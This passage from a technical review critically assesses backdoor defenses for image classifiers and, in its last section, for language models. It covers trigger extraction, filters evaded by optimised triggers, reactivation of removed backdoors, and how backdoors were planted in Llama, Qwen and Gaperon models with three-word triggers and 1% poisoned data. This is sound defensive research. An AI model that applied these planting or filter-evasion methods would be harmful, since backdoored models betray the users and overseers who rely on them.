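Small differences in the table mean little, because each team trained its own backdoored networks. Before any defense, CA averaged 91.1% in Huo and Wolter's experiments and 95.0% in those of Yan and colleagues, so the defenses don't account for all of the gap in the last column. The teams also tested different sets of attacks. Data-free distillation has one of the lowest average ASRs, but every trigger in its test fits its assumption about trigger size.

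The two text defenses differ more clearly. A syntactic trigger on SST-2 had an ASR of 2.5% after BeDKD and 29.7% after Recover-Pruning. BeDKD has the advantage of using poisoned examples, which provide direct information about the trigger. A defender who downloaded a finished network would not have these examples, and an attacker who changes the weights directly leaves none. Anti-backdoor learning, honeypot modules, *Learning from Distinction* and NT-ML also depend on a poisoned training set.

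Most of these tests also used heavily poisoned data. Pang and colleagues and Huo and Wolter poisoned 10% of the training images in the attacks that change labels, about as much as Li and colleagues and far more than a patch attack needs. With fewer poisoned examples, a network may learn the trigger later and forget it more easily, which would weaken the signals that anti-backdoor learning and Recover-Pruning rely on. An attacker could also train the network to suppress such a signal. Huo and Wolter did not test attacks designed to survive distillation, which they leave to future work.

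## Tests in which the backdoor depends on normal behaviour

Extraction works only if the backdoor survives while the network loses its ability to classify ordinary images. The 12 attacks in the main BaDExpert comparison use very different triggers, but they all teach the network the same simple rule, which is to output the target class whenever the trigger is present. A network can follow that rule without recognising anything else in the picture, so it can lose the ability to identify cats and still label every cat image that contains the trigger "truck".

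An attacker can choose a rule that is harder to separate from the normal task, such as one where the trigger changes each image's label to the class listed just before its true one. On CIFAR-10, a triggered cat is then labelled "bird" and a triggered dog "deer". To follow this rule, the network must recognise both the image's true class and the trigger. If extraction destroys the ability to tell cats from dogs, the expert should also stop producing the labels the attacker wants.

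Xie and colleagues ran five tests in which the backdoor was meant to depend on normal behaviour. Such an attack directly tests the assumption behind extraction, even if its trigger is a plain white square. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Link to normal behaviour | ASR before defense | AUROC of BaDExpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT | The trigger works only on certain source classes | 99.3 | 97.5 |
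| Adaptive blend | Some triggered training images keep their correct labels | 85.4 | 99.6 |
| Adaptive patch | Some triggered training images keep their correct labels | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| All-to-all | The true class determines the target class | 89.1 | 95.5 |
| Natural backdoor | The network learned the trigger from clean data | 99.2 | 92.3 |

BaDExpert still worked in all of these tests, but it made more mistakes in some. It wrongly ranked 4.5% of pairs of triggered and clean inputs for the all-to-all attack and 7.7% for the natural backdoor, compared with an average of 1.0% for the 12 standard attacks. Xie and colleagues report only AUROC for these tests, so it is unclear how many triggered inputs would pass a filter that rejects 1% of clean images.

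### Source-specific and adaptive poisoning

TaCT is a source-specific attack, so its trigger affects images from only one or a few classes. For example, the trigger might make the network label a cat as a truck but have no effect on a ship. The network has to recognise cats for this to work, but it does not need to tell the other nine classes apart. The expert also keeps some normal behaviour, which may be enough for this backdoor, because extraction usually stops while CA is still above 40%. The AUROC of 97.5% is encouraging, but TaCT is a fairly mild test of whether extraction works when the backdoor depends on normal behaviour.

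Many defenses assume that triggered and clean images form separate groups in a network's internal features. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) confirms that this holds for a wide range of earlier attacks, then introduces the two adaptive attacks, for which it can fail. Both attacks include triggered images with correct labels in the training data, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class.

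BaDExpert did as well on these attacks as on the standard ones. This is only weak evidence that it would work when the backdoor depends on normal behaviour, because a successful trigger still sends images to one target class whatever they show. The attacks make triggered images harder to distinguish from clean ones inside the network. That is a more serious test for defenses that look for separate groups of features than for one like BaDExpert that relies on forgetting normal behaviour.

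### All-to-all attacks

Of the planted backdoors, the all-to-all attack depends most on normal behaviour, because the network needs the true class to find the target. AUROC was still 95.5%, although by the argument above, extraction should have damaged this backdoor badly.

The helper network may explain much of this. When the suspect network labels a triggered cat image "bird", a helper without the backdoor gives "bird" low confidence, so the input looks suspicious even if the expert has lost the backdoor. Xie and colleagues do not report the expert's ASR on this attack or how well the expert detects triggered inputs without the helper, so the result does not show that extraction preserved the backdoor.

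Alternatively, the expert may have kept it. Zhu and colleagues found that training on wrong labels mostly changed the layers near a network's output. An expert might therefore stop naming cats correctly while its earlier layers still distinguish them from dogs, and the backdoor could use that distinction. In that case, CA would overstate how much normal behaviour the extraction had erased.

Xie and colleagues avoided one misleading result because their attack moves each label to the previous class, whereas extraction trains the expert to move each label to the next class. If both had moved labels in the same direction, an expert that ignored the trigger could still have produced the attacker's labels, and the filter would have appeared to work. The usual all-to-all attack moves labels to the next class, so a repeat of the test with that attack would need a different set of wrong labels for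 extraction.

### Natural backdoors in clean networks

A network can respond to a trigger that nobody planted. In *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021) searched trained networks for a single pattern that could stand for a whole class. On CIFAR-10, a pattern covering 5% of the image could account for 59% of the network's original accuracy on its class. Larger patterns were generally more predictive but contained more background noise.

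Xie and colleagues used this approach to find triggers in networks trained only on clean data. Such a trigger consists of cues the network learned while doing its normal job, so one might expect it to stop working when the network forgets that job. They then ran the usual extraction and measured the experts directly:

| Dataset | ASR before and after extraction | CA before and after extraction | AUROC of BaDExpert |
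|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.2 → 95.3 | 94.2 → 44.8 | 92.3 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.3 → 83.0 | 96.8 → 41.0 | 92.8 |

This is the best evidence in the set that extraction tolerates some dependence on normal behaviour, because it does not rely on the helper. On CIFAR-10, the network lost about half its accuracy on ordinary images but only 3.9 points of its response to the trigger. The result on traffic signs is weaker, since ASR fell by 16.3 points and AUROC was 92.8%, compared with an average of 100.0% for the seven planted attacks on the same dataset.

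The result also makes it harder to describe extraction as recovering something an attacker added, because these networks had no added part. It fits the simpler explanation given earlier, that small changes to the weights break the weaker responses first. Extraction would then preserve whatever the network responds to most strongly, including planted triggers and some natural ones.

For an input filter, this is mostly an advantage, because an attacker can exploit a natural trigger too. But it is a problem for a defender who wants to know whether her supplier tampered with the network. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, warns that a detector may mistake natural vulnerabilities in a clean model for a planted backdoor. An expert with a high ASR on some trigger also does not prove that anyone planted it.

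### Triggers chosen against the expert

The attacker can also leave the backdoored network as it is and change the trigger she uses after deployment. The simplest change is to make the trigger fainter, but this reduces the attack's success more than it reduces detection. With the blended trigger at 15% strength instead of 20%, ASR fell to 51.6% and AUROC only to 98.4%. At 10% strength, AUROC fell to 94.4%, but ASR was just 5.0%.

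A better-informed attacker can look for a new trigger that works on the suspect network but not on the expert. Xie and colleagues tested this on a network with a patch backdoor and on one with a blended backdoor, using eight settings for each. AUROC averaged 87.0% for the patch backdoor and 57.6% for the blended one, with a worst case of 36.4%. At 36.4%, the filter rates a triggered input as less suspicious than a clean one in almost two-thirds of pairs. The main text gives 87.0% as the lowest figure, and the results for the blended backdoor appear only in the appendix.

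Keeping the expert secret would probably not help the defender. Xie and colleagues found that an attacker who trained her own expert in the same way did about as well as one with access to the defender's expert. They did not report what happens if the attacker and defender use different training settings.

The helper does not prevent this, partly because of how BaDExpert combines its networks. In the earlier example, the filter rejected a triggered cat image with a score of 0.042. If a new trigger lowers the expert's confidence in "dog" from 0.96 to 0.01 while the helper's stays at 0.02, the two terms become 0.02/(0.5 × 0.01) = 4 and 0.99/0.48 = 2.1. The score is then 2.1, far above the threshold of 0.1, so the filter accepts the image even though the helper's answer has not changed.

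Xie and colleagues reply that evading the filter costs the attacker either success or stealth. They measure stealth by mask area, the same quantity that Neural Cleanse penalises. Their results support this reply for the patch but not for the blended trigger:

| Network and trigger | Mask area | ASR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor, original trigger | 9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Patch backdoor, small new trigger | 5.3 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
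| Patch backdoor, most evasive new trigger | 59.8 | 94.5 | 57.2 |
| Blended backdoor, original trigger | about 205 | 91.9 | 99.2 |
| Blended backdoor, most evasive new trigger | 59.1 | 96.7 | 36.4 |

On the patch network, the attacker needed a mask more than six times the area of the original patch to bring AUROC close to chance. New triggers smaller than the original were easy to detect. On the blended network, the most evasive trigger had a higher ASR than the original and less than a third of its mask area, so by Xie and colleagues' own measures the attacker did not have to give up stealth or success. In six of the eight settings for that network, ASR was above 72% while AUROC stayed below 69%.

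The human tests of warping showed that mask area is an imperfect measure of stealth, so someone would have to show people the new triggers to find out whether they are easier to notice. But many systems process images that nobody looks at, and in those systems the filter is the only obstacle.

The expert misses the new triggers because, by construction, they rely on something in the suspect network that extraction has removed or weakened. This may include part of the network's normal behaviour. If it does, an attacker can make the backdoor depend on normal behaviour after training, just by choosing a different input, so the defender is not protected even if the backdoor looked independent when tested.

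### The same trigger with a different rule

Most comparisons of defenses change the trigger and the rule together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) kept the trigger fixed as a 3-by-3 white square on CIFAR-10 images and varied the number of target classes from one to ten. They poisoned 5% of the training images. When there was more than one target, an image's true class determined its target.

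The tests covered six defenses, including Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning, SCALE-UP and anti-backdoor learning. With a single target class, every defense reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.4% to below 12.1%. With several target classes, ASR after defense stayed above 70% in half of the settings. The trigger was the same square in both cases, so its appearance cannot explain the difference.

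The number of targets alone does not explain the attack's resistance to IBD-PSC either. This detector amplifies a network's internal activations and checks whether its prediction changes. Wang, Tian and colleagues added an unlearning step to it so that they could compare it with defenses that repair networks. They then compared their attack, in which one trigger leads to different targets depending on the true class, with one that uses a separate trigger for each target class, so that the network does not need the true class. IBD-PSC kept the attack success rate (ASR) of the separate-trigger attack below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets, but did so for their own attack only with two.

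A defense that assumes nothing about what a trigger looks like can therefore still depend on how the backdoor relates to the normal task. Anti-backdoor learning, for instance, does not describe a trigger, but it assumes that the network learns the backdoor early. That assumption is much less reasonable when the network has to learn ten different answers and when to give each one.

The results in *TED++* separate the two properties in another way. The attacks include SSDT, which varies the trigger from image to image, as Dynamic does, and restricts it to certain source classes, as TaCT does. The AUROC of three detectors on CIFAR-10 was:

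| Attack | Trigger varies between images | Restricted to source classes | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | No | No | 96.4 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Dynamic | Yes | No | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| TaCT | No | Yes | 60.0 | 83.4 | 100.0 |
| SSDT | Yes | Yes | 49.7 | 48.5 | 99.8 |

Varying the trigger alone did not hurt SCALE-UP or IBD-PSC. Restricting it to certain classes hurt both defenses, and combining the two changes reduced them to chance. TED++ was unaffected because it instead checks, at each layer of the network, how close an input is to clean images of the predicted class. A triggered cat image classified as "truck" may still look like a cat in the early layers, and there is no reason to expect this to change when the backdoor has to recognise cats. However, TED++ was less reliable with more classes, and its AUROC for SSDT was 79.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has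 200 classes.

Other recent defenses have similar limits. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports that its basic method cannot identify an all-to-all attack by itself, because the network learns the trigger as part of every class. The defender needs to know the attack's configuration or use a version of the method that does not require a target class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relies on the network learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Its adaptive test uses an attack designed to slow that learning. The attack still planted a backdoor, with an ASR of 99.99% and a CA of 88.2%.

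A backdoor that depends on the true class is harder to plant. When Wang, Tian and colleagues poisoned only 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target class and 43.8% with ten. But choosing better target classes raised the success rate by an average of 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.4 on CIFAR-100. Wang, Tian and colleagues did not test BaDExpert, and Xie and colleagues tried only one all-to-all attack, so nobody has measured how well extraction works as the number of targets grows.

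## Whether the backdoor is a separate part of the network

Researchers who extract or remove a backdoor often describe it as something they have isolated. Inside a network, that could mean one of three things:

- Particular neurons or weights carry the backdoor, so switching them off removes it and leaves the normal behaviour intact.
- The trigger shifts the network's internal features in a consistent direction, although every neuron may take part in the shift.
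- The backdoor and the normal behaviour share all their parts and merely react differently to some change, such as gentle unlearning.

A backdoor can depend on a direction in a layer's activations without having its own set of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations a and b, and the network recognises ordinary classes from a + b and the trigger from a − b. Switching off either neuron damages both behaviours. But a defender who knows which combinations the network uses can replace both activations with their average, which sets a − b to zero and leaves a + b unchanged.

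The unlearning curves are evidence only of a difference in behaviour, since the earlier example with a single shared weight produces the same curves. That difference is enough for BaDExpert, which only needs an expert that still responds to the trigger, but pruning works only if the backdoor has neurons that the normal task does not need.

### Neurons that carry the backdoor

The idea of "backdoor neurons" goes back to *Fine-Pruning* (2018). In a backdoored face-recognition network, some neurons in the last convolutional layer were inactive on clean images and active on triggered ones. In all three cases in the paper, ASR dropped sharply once the defender pruned enough of the neurons that were inactive on clean images. But an attacker can avoid using such neurons, as in the "pruning-aware" attack the paper describes. Fine-pruning also often failed in tests by Xie and colleagues.

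*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) presents a test that does not depend on quiet neurons. Like the earlier weight perturbation, it slightly rescales each neuron to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a clean network, the errors went to a class unrelated to any attack. In networks with a patch or input-specific backdoor, they reproduced the backdoor behaviour, even though no image contained a trigger. Some neurons must therefore strongly influence the backdoor, but they may have other uses too.

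Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, turned this effect into a defense. To test a network, they:

1. Find the small relative changes to its weights and biases (up to 30% on CIFAR-10) that most increase its loss on about 500 clean images.
2. Learn a mask m that splits the features z entering the final layer into two parts. The part m·z should classify clean images well and the part (1 − m)·z should classify them badly. A penalty λ|m| keeps the mask from claiming every feature.
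3. Apply the changes from step 1, keep only the features (1 − m)·z, and check whether the predictions pile up in one class.

On CIFAR-10, BAN classified 97.2% of networks correctly across five attacks and three architectures, and flagged none of the 60 clean ones. Neural Cleanse classified 60.6% correctly. To repair a network, Xu and colleagues fine-tune it on clean images so that it gives the right labels both with and without the changes to its neurons. This cut the average attack success rate from 99.3% to 2.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. Plain fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 38.8%.

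These results support BAN as a defense, but its mask doesn't reliably show where the backdoor is. For the patch attack, both parts of the features classified clean images about equally well, with losses of 0.21 and 0.26. For warps and an input-specific attack, the supposed backdoor part had losses of 2.34 and 2.25, close to the loss of ln 10, or 2.30, from guessing uniformly among ten classes. These high losses may not show that the backdoor was separated, because the mask had left less than 10% of the features in that part, which may be too little to classify anything. Xu and colleagues give the same explanation for a high loss on the patch attack when they drop the penalty.

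The split also depends heavily on λ. In one example, raising λ from 0.7 to 0.8 shrank the mask from 7,898 to 597, out of a maximum of 8,192.

Xu and colleagues also found that searching for distinct backdoor features can make a defense depend on the trigger type again. They tested BTI-DBF, the inversion method mentioned earlier that separates benign from backdoor features, on 20 networks per attack. It flagged all 20 networks whose trigger reduced the colour levels, but only five with a patch and none with a blended trigger. Neural Cleanse flagged every network with a patch or blended trigger and none with reduced colours. BTI-DBF assumes that triggers have a prominent effect on the features, which patches do not, but it does not assume that triggers are small. Adding a penalty on the size of its mask raised its detections to 18 for the patch and 20 for the blended trigger.

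### A direction in feature space

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues look for a direction instead. They apply the trigger to images that the network classifies correctly and record the 512 features entering the final layer. If μ_clean is the mean of the features without the trigger and μ_trig is the mean with it, the backdoor direction is

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖.

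Dividing by the length keeps the direction of the shift and discards its size.

To test this direction in a network with a patch backdoor, they moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along d without changing the images. They measured the movement as a fraction of the distance that the real trigger moves each image's features. The average probability of the target class was about 7% with no movement, about 90% at 0.6 of the full distance, and nearly 100% at the full distance.

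The trigger's average shift is therefore enough to produce the attacker's output. But the final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features, so moving far enough along any direction that raises one class's score more than the others' will produce that class. In a clean network, moving from the average features of cats towards those of trucks should give a similar curve. Abad, Franch and colleagues do not report this comparison, so the test does not establish that the direction is specific to the backdoor.

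Removing the direction is a better test, because it can reveal what else the network used it for. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, computed a similar mean difference r, scaled to length 1, and changed the weight matrices that write to the network's main internal state:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W.

After this change, those matrices can no longer produce output along r. Over 33 networks, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while CA fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, where one network kept an ASR of 53.9%. So a single direction can control most of these backdoors, however many neurons are involved.

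The small loss of CA understates the damage to normal behaviour. Each class makes up 1% of the CIFAR-100 test images, so a network could stop recognising the target class entirely and lose only about one point of CA. In CIFAR-100 networks with 5% of the training data poisoned, recall (apparently the share of ordinary target-class images that the network still recognises) fell from 90% to zero for a Trojan patch, from 73% to 38% for reduced colour levels, and from 89% to 74% for the input-specific attack ISSBA. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 10% poisoned, it fell by 4 points for the Trojan patch and ISSBA and by 24 for warps. The backdoor direction therefore seems to overlap, to varying degrees, with the features that the network uses to recognise the target class.

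The type of trigger also affects where in the network the direction appears. A vision transformer divides an image into squares, processes them in parallel and collects the information used for its decision in one extra slot. Karayalçin and colleagues found that warps, reduced colours and ISSBA reached this slot in earlier layers than fixed patterns did. They suggest that the network can detect these subtle distortions within each square, whereas it must detect different parts of a fixed pattern in different places.

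They used this to build a detector that examines only the network's weights. It easily detected triggers that warp the image or reduce its colours, gave borderline results on ISSBA, and missed patch triggers. The detector contains no description of a trigger, but its success still depends on the trigger type.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* subtracts a backdoor's direction from a network's weights. It also measures how much that direction interferes with a clean one in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. The clean direction is what remains of the change training made to the weights after the subtraction, so this test requires the trigger too.

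A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot compute any of these directions, so Karayalçin and colleagues present theirs as a research tool rather than a defense.

### Other ways to reach the target class

If the backdoor is a direction d in feature space, inputs other than the attacker's trigger might also shift features along d. Abad, Franch and colleagues call such inputs alternative triggers. They searched for a small change to each image that would make the network predict the target class and move the image's features along d.

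They then repaired ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with BAN or neural attention distillation (NAD) and repeated the search. The table shows how often (%) the original triggers and the new changes made a network predict the target class.

| Attack | Original, after BAN | New, after BAN | Original, after NAD | New, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blended | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
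| Warp | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-specific (Dynamic) | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

An original-trigger rate of about 10% is close to chance. Clean networks scored the same in this study, probably because the test included images that already belonged to the target class. By this measure, the repairs worked in every case except BAN on the input-specific attack.

Abad, Franch and colleagues conclude that the repairs left the backdoor in place. However, small adversarial changes can push images into a chosen class even in a network that never had a backdoor. To attribute the new results to the backdoor, the researchers would have to show that the same search succeeds much less often on clean networks, but they tested those networks only with the original triggers.

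Several of its other results suggest that ordinary adversarial weakness explains much of the success. A standard targeted attack, which does not use the backdoor direction, moved 97% to 99% of images into the target class on the unrepaired patch, blended and warping networks. Before any repair, the warping trigger worked only 60.3% of the time, less often than the new changes did after repair. The networks also had a CA of only about 79%, compared with about 94% for ResNet-18 in many other studies. Less accurate networks may classify many images by a narrow margin, which would make those images easier to push into another class.

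After a network had unlearned one set of new changes, a fresh search still succeeded at least 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 for the patch, blended and warping backdoors. Abad, Franch and colleagues attribute this to a large backdoor region that can be entered in many ways. But a fresh search could easily succeed after brief training against ordinary adversarial changes too, because such training covers only a few of the changes that work.

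The best evidence for their interpretation is that the new changes move features along d more than a standard attack does. This could still be a side effect of reaching the target class, since they measured the features just before the final decision. Karayalçin and colleagues measured the same kind of alignment throughout a network, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They used adversarial changes that did not aim for any particular class, and compared the images that ended up in the target class with those that ended up elsewhere.

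For warps on CIFAR-100, the average alignment in a middle layer was 0.68 for images that reached the target class and −0.12 for the others, which is good evidence that the changes activated the backdoor. For patches, the corresponding averages in that layer were 0.03 and 0.04. They differed only near the output, and were 0.27 and 0.02 in the last layer listed. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the predicted class, so alignment near the output is weak evidence that a change has activated a backdoor, at least for patches.

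### The same search on clean networks

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, ran a similar search and included clean networks. They looked for one small change to the original trigger that would make it work again on every image. They backdoored networks with seven attacks and repaired them with six methods. They then tested an attacker with full access to the repaired network and one who could only query it. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

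| Network and data | Clean, full access | Repaired, full access | Clean, queries only | Repaired, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |

Repaired networks were more vulnerable than clean ones in every row, so some trace of the backdoor probably remained. But on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, most of the attacks would have succeeded without any backdoor. They succeeded on clean networks 85.0% of the time, about as often as on the repaired networks in the study by Abad, Franch and colleagues. The two searches differ, but that study looked for a separate change to each image, which is normally easier to find than one change that works on all of them.

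The averages for repaired networks also include some networks that the defense had not repaired. Neural Cleanse, for instance, left four of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with their original ASR. For the four methods that reduced the average ASR below 7%, the new search succeeded 92.2% of the time with full access and 58.5% with queries only. The rates for clean networks were 85.0% and 57.0%, so an attacker limited to queries gained almost nothing from the old backdoor. The gap was much wider on Tiny-ImageNet.

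Zhu, Liang and Wu also looked for the backdoor inside repaired networks. They selected the neurons whose activations change most when the trigger appears, and compared those activations in the backdoored, repaired and clean networks. Their score is 1 if the repaired network matches the backdoored one, and 0 if it is no more similar to the backdoored one than the clean network is. Repaired networks scored high even when their attack success rate was close to zero. The scores also usually correlated strongly with how easily a new search succeeded.

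This score may partly reflect how the networks were trained. A repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, while the clean one is trained separately, so even neurons unrelated to the trigger should be more alike between the repaired and backdoored networks than between the clean and backdoored ones. Comparing the scores for those neurons would show how much of the similarity comes from the backdoor.

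In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) first searched for image changes that would reactivate a backdoor, but the changes they found also fooled clean networks. They then restricted the search to changes that did not fool a network repaired using the real trigger. On CIFAR-10, the restricted changes raised the ASR of repaired networks by about 66 points on average but had little effect on clean networks or on images without the original trigger. The repaired networks must therefore still have treated triggered images differently from clean ones, even though the trigger alone no longer worked.

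Later defenses have not solved the problem. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that the ASR of such a reactivation attack on its repaired traffic-sign networks stayed below 50% in half of the tests. An older method, SAU, kept triggered images out of the target class somewhat more often, but the networks repaired by the different methods were about equally likely to label the reactivated images correctly.

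### Relearning a removed backdoor

Min and colleagues also measured how quickly a repaired network relearns its backdoor. They trained each network for five passes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the target label. On ResNet-18, clean networks reached an ASR of at most 8.1%, while networks repaired by one of five methods, including pruning, fine-tuning and trigger inversion, reached between 54.9% and 100%. The backdoor did not always return on the larger ResNet-50, where one fine-tuning method kept the ASR of the patch attack at 17.9%.

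This is stronger evidence of a remaining trace than the success of a new perturbation, because the clean networks had the same training and learned almost nothing. It doesn't mean that the repaired networks contained a working backdoor, since someone had to change their weights first. That could happen if the owner later adapts the network using data an attacker has poisoned.

Networks repaired with the real trigger and correct labels resisted relearning the backdoor, with an ASR of at most 4.9%. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to the position of the repaired network's weights. They blended the weights of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original. After most other repairs, the average ASR rose above 20% once the original made up more than half of the blend. After repair with the real trigger, it was still at or below 2% at that point and stayed low until the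 original's share exceeded about 80%. But this repair also taught the network to label triggered images correctly, which could slow relearning even if the network still detected the trigger.

Min and colleagues' own defense, path-aware minimization, tries to achieve the same result without the real trigger. It computes each training step from weights shifted partway back towards the backdoored network, so the repaired network ends up further from the backdoored one. The average ASR after relearning was 4.6% on ResNet-18 with 5% of the training data poisoned. However, the method needs a reconstructed trigger, so it relies on the same assumptions as trigger inversion. On CIFAR-10, they also used a larger shift for patches and label-consistent attacks than for blended triggers and ISSBA, and a defender would not know which to choose.

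### What a low attack success rate shows

A low ASR on the known trigger means that the trigger, applied as in the test, rarely produces the attacker's output. This helps if the attacker cannot adapt the trigger or influence later training, but it does not make the network equivalent to one that never had a backdoor. In experiments by Min and colleagues, the patch trigger had an ASR of 0.8% on a network after one fine-tuning repair, compared with 0.6% on a clean network. After the same brief retraining of both networks, the ASR was 100% on the repaired network and 0.2% on the clean one.

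Finding another input that reaches the target class does not prove that the backdoor survived, either. Anyone judging whether a repaired network still has a backdoor should compare it with clean networks of similar accuracy, using the same search and retraining. The retraining test and the ASR measurement both require the original trigger, so a defender who has never seen it can't run either on her own network. She has to rely on how well the repair worked on other networks, against triggers that researchers chose.

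## Language models: one removal, several triggers

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, and the attacks and measures described so far rely on that. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An attacker can make it switch languages, insult the user, refuse every request or insert a line of harmful code into a program, so there is no single target class. Researchers need a separate way to measure attack success rate (ASR) for each behaviour, such as a program that identifies the language of the answer to detect a language switch.

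The label-shifting step that Xie and colleagues use for extraction has no direct equivalent for language models. A classifier that can no longer tell cats from dogs can still output "truck", but a language model trained to predict the wrong token everywhere would soon stop writing grammatical text, and a backdoor that makes it continue in French needs French grammar. Only a very simple behaviour, such as printing one fixed sentence, seems likely to survive. The studies in this section therefore try to remove backdoors without extracting them first.

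### Removing one backdoor at a time

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether a model that learns to ignore one trigger also stops responding to others. They used six models, a small one (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) and a larger one (8 billion) from each of three families: Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon. Their eight backdoors fall into four classes:

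| Class | What the model does after the trigger | How they detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Language switching | Continues in French, or in German | Language-identification program |
| Sentiment steering | Describes something positive, or something negative | Sentiment classifier |
| Fixed continuation | Writes "MY NAME IS BOB", or the same with "ALICE" | Search for the exact words |
| Case manipulation | Writes only capitals, or only lower case | Check of the characters |

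Each trigger consists of three uncommon words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle" for Bob. Bouger and colleagues planted the backdoors by training each model for 50 more steps on educational web pages. For each backdoor, they altered 1% of the samples by cutting the text after 25 to 50 words, then adding the trigger and the attacker's continuation. They planted only six backdoors in the Gaperon models, because Gaperon's developers had deliberately built in the other two, which are harmless and use French and German, during the original training.

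To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 more steps on about 84 million tokens of new web text. They inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples but left the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers. Afterwards, they added each trigger to 1,000 unseen texts and examined the model's next 25 tokens.

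The backdoors still worked after the control run, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the results of the other runs. On the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most such effects ran in both directions. On the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. It also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the team had planted much later, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. No removal lowered a model's score by as much as one point, compared with the control run, on any of three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

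The fixed sentences were the exception in every model. Removing other classes of backdoor left the Bob and Alice triggers working almost every time, although removing Bob or Alice affected some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism. A simpler possibility is that the model produces one memorised sentence by a much wider margin than it produces a general change of style, so the same disturbance does not prevent it.

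The main weakness of the experiment is that the triggers all look alike. Even Gaperon's original triggers are three odd, Latin-looking words. A model might learn to ignore any three strange words in the middle of ordinary text, and the result would then be weak evidence about attackers who use a common phrase or a sentence structure. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Bob and Alice triggers have the same form and survived. But when Bouger and colleagues replaced the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, though removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They note that this pair may not have been the best choice, since case backdoors transfer to French more strongly, but it is their only test with a different kind of trigger.

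### The activation-shift distance

To explain which removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues compare what each one changes inside the model. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token's position separately. For a component ℓ and a text x, let h_ℓ(x) be the component's activation at the last token before removal and h′_ℓ(x) the activation after it. The shift is

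d_ℓ(x) = δ( h_ℓ(x), h′_ℓ(x) )

where δ is normally the cosine distance, which is zero when the two activations point the same way. Averaging over texts that end in a given trigger gives one number per component, d̄_ℓ. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) between removals i and j is then

CASD = Σ_ℓ | d̄_ℓ(i) − d̄_ℓ(j) |.

Suppose a model had only three components, and that removing the French backdoor shifted them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.0 on texts with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor shifted them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on the same texts, the distance between the two sets of shifts would be 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If removing the Bob backdoor shifted them by 0.0, 0.1 and 0.1, its distance from the French removal would be 0.7. We would expect the German removal to suppress the French backdoor and the Bob removal to leave it intact.

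The real models roughly followed this pattern. As each removal proceeded, the ASR of the other backdoor stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and ASR, which is 1 when the cases have the same order on both measures, was between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 for the two Gaperon models.

The correlation is weaker evidence about mechanism than it looks. Once a model stops switching to French after the trigger, its activations just before the answer must change, probably in many of the same components that change when someone removes the French backdoor directly. A small distance could therefore be a result of successful suppression instead of its cause. To show that the distance predicts transfer, researchers would need to measure it early in a run, before ASR has fallen. The distance also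 ignores direction, so two removals that push a head's activation equally far in opposite directions count as identical.

A defender could not use this distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires texts with the backdoor's trigger and a model from which someone has already removed the backdoor.

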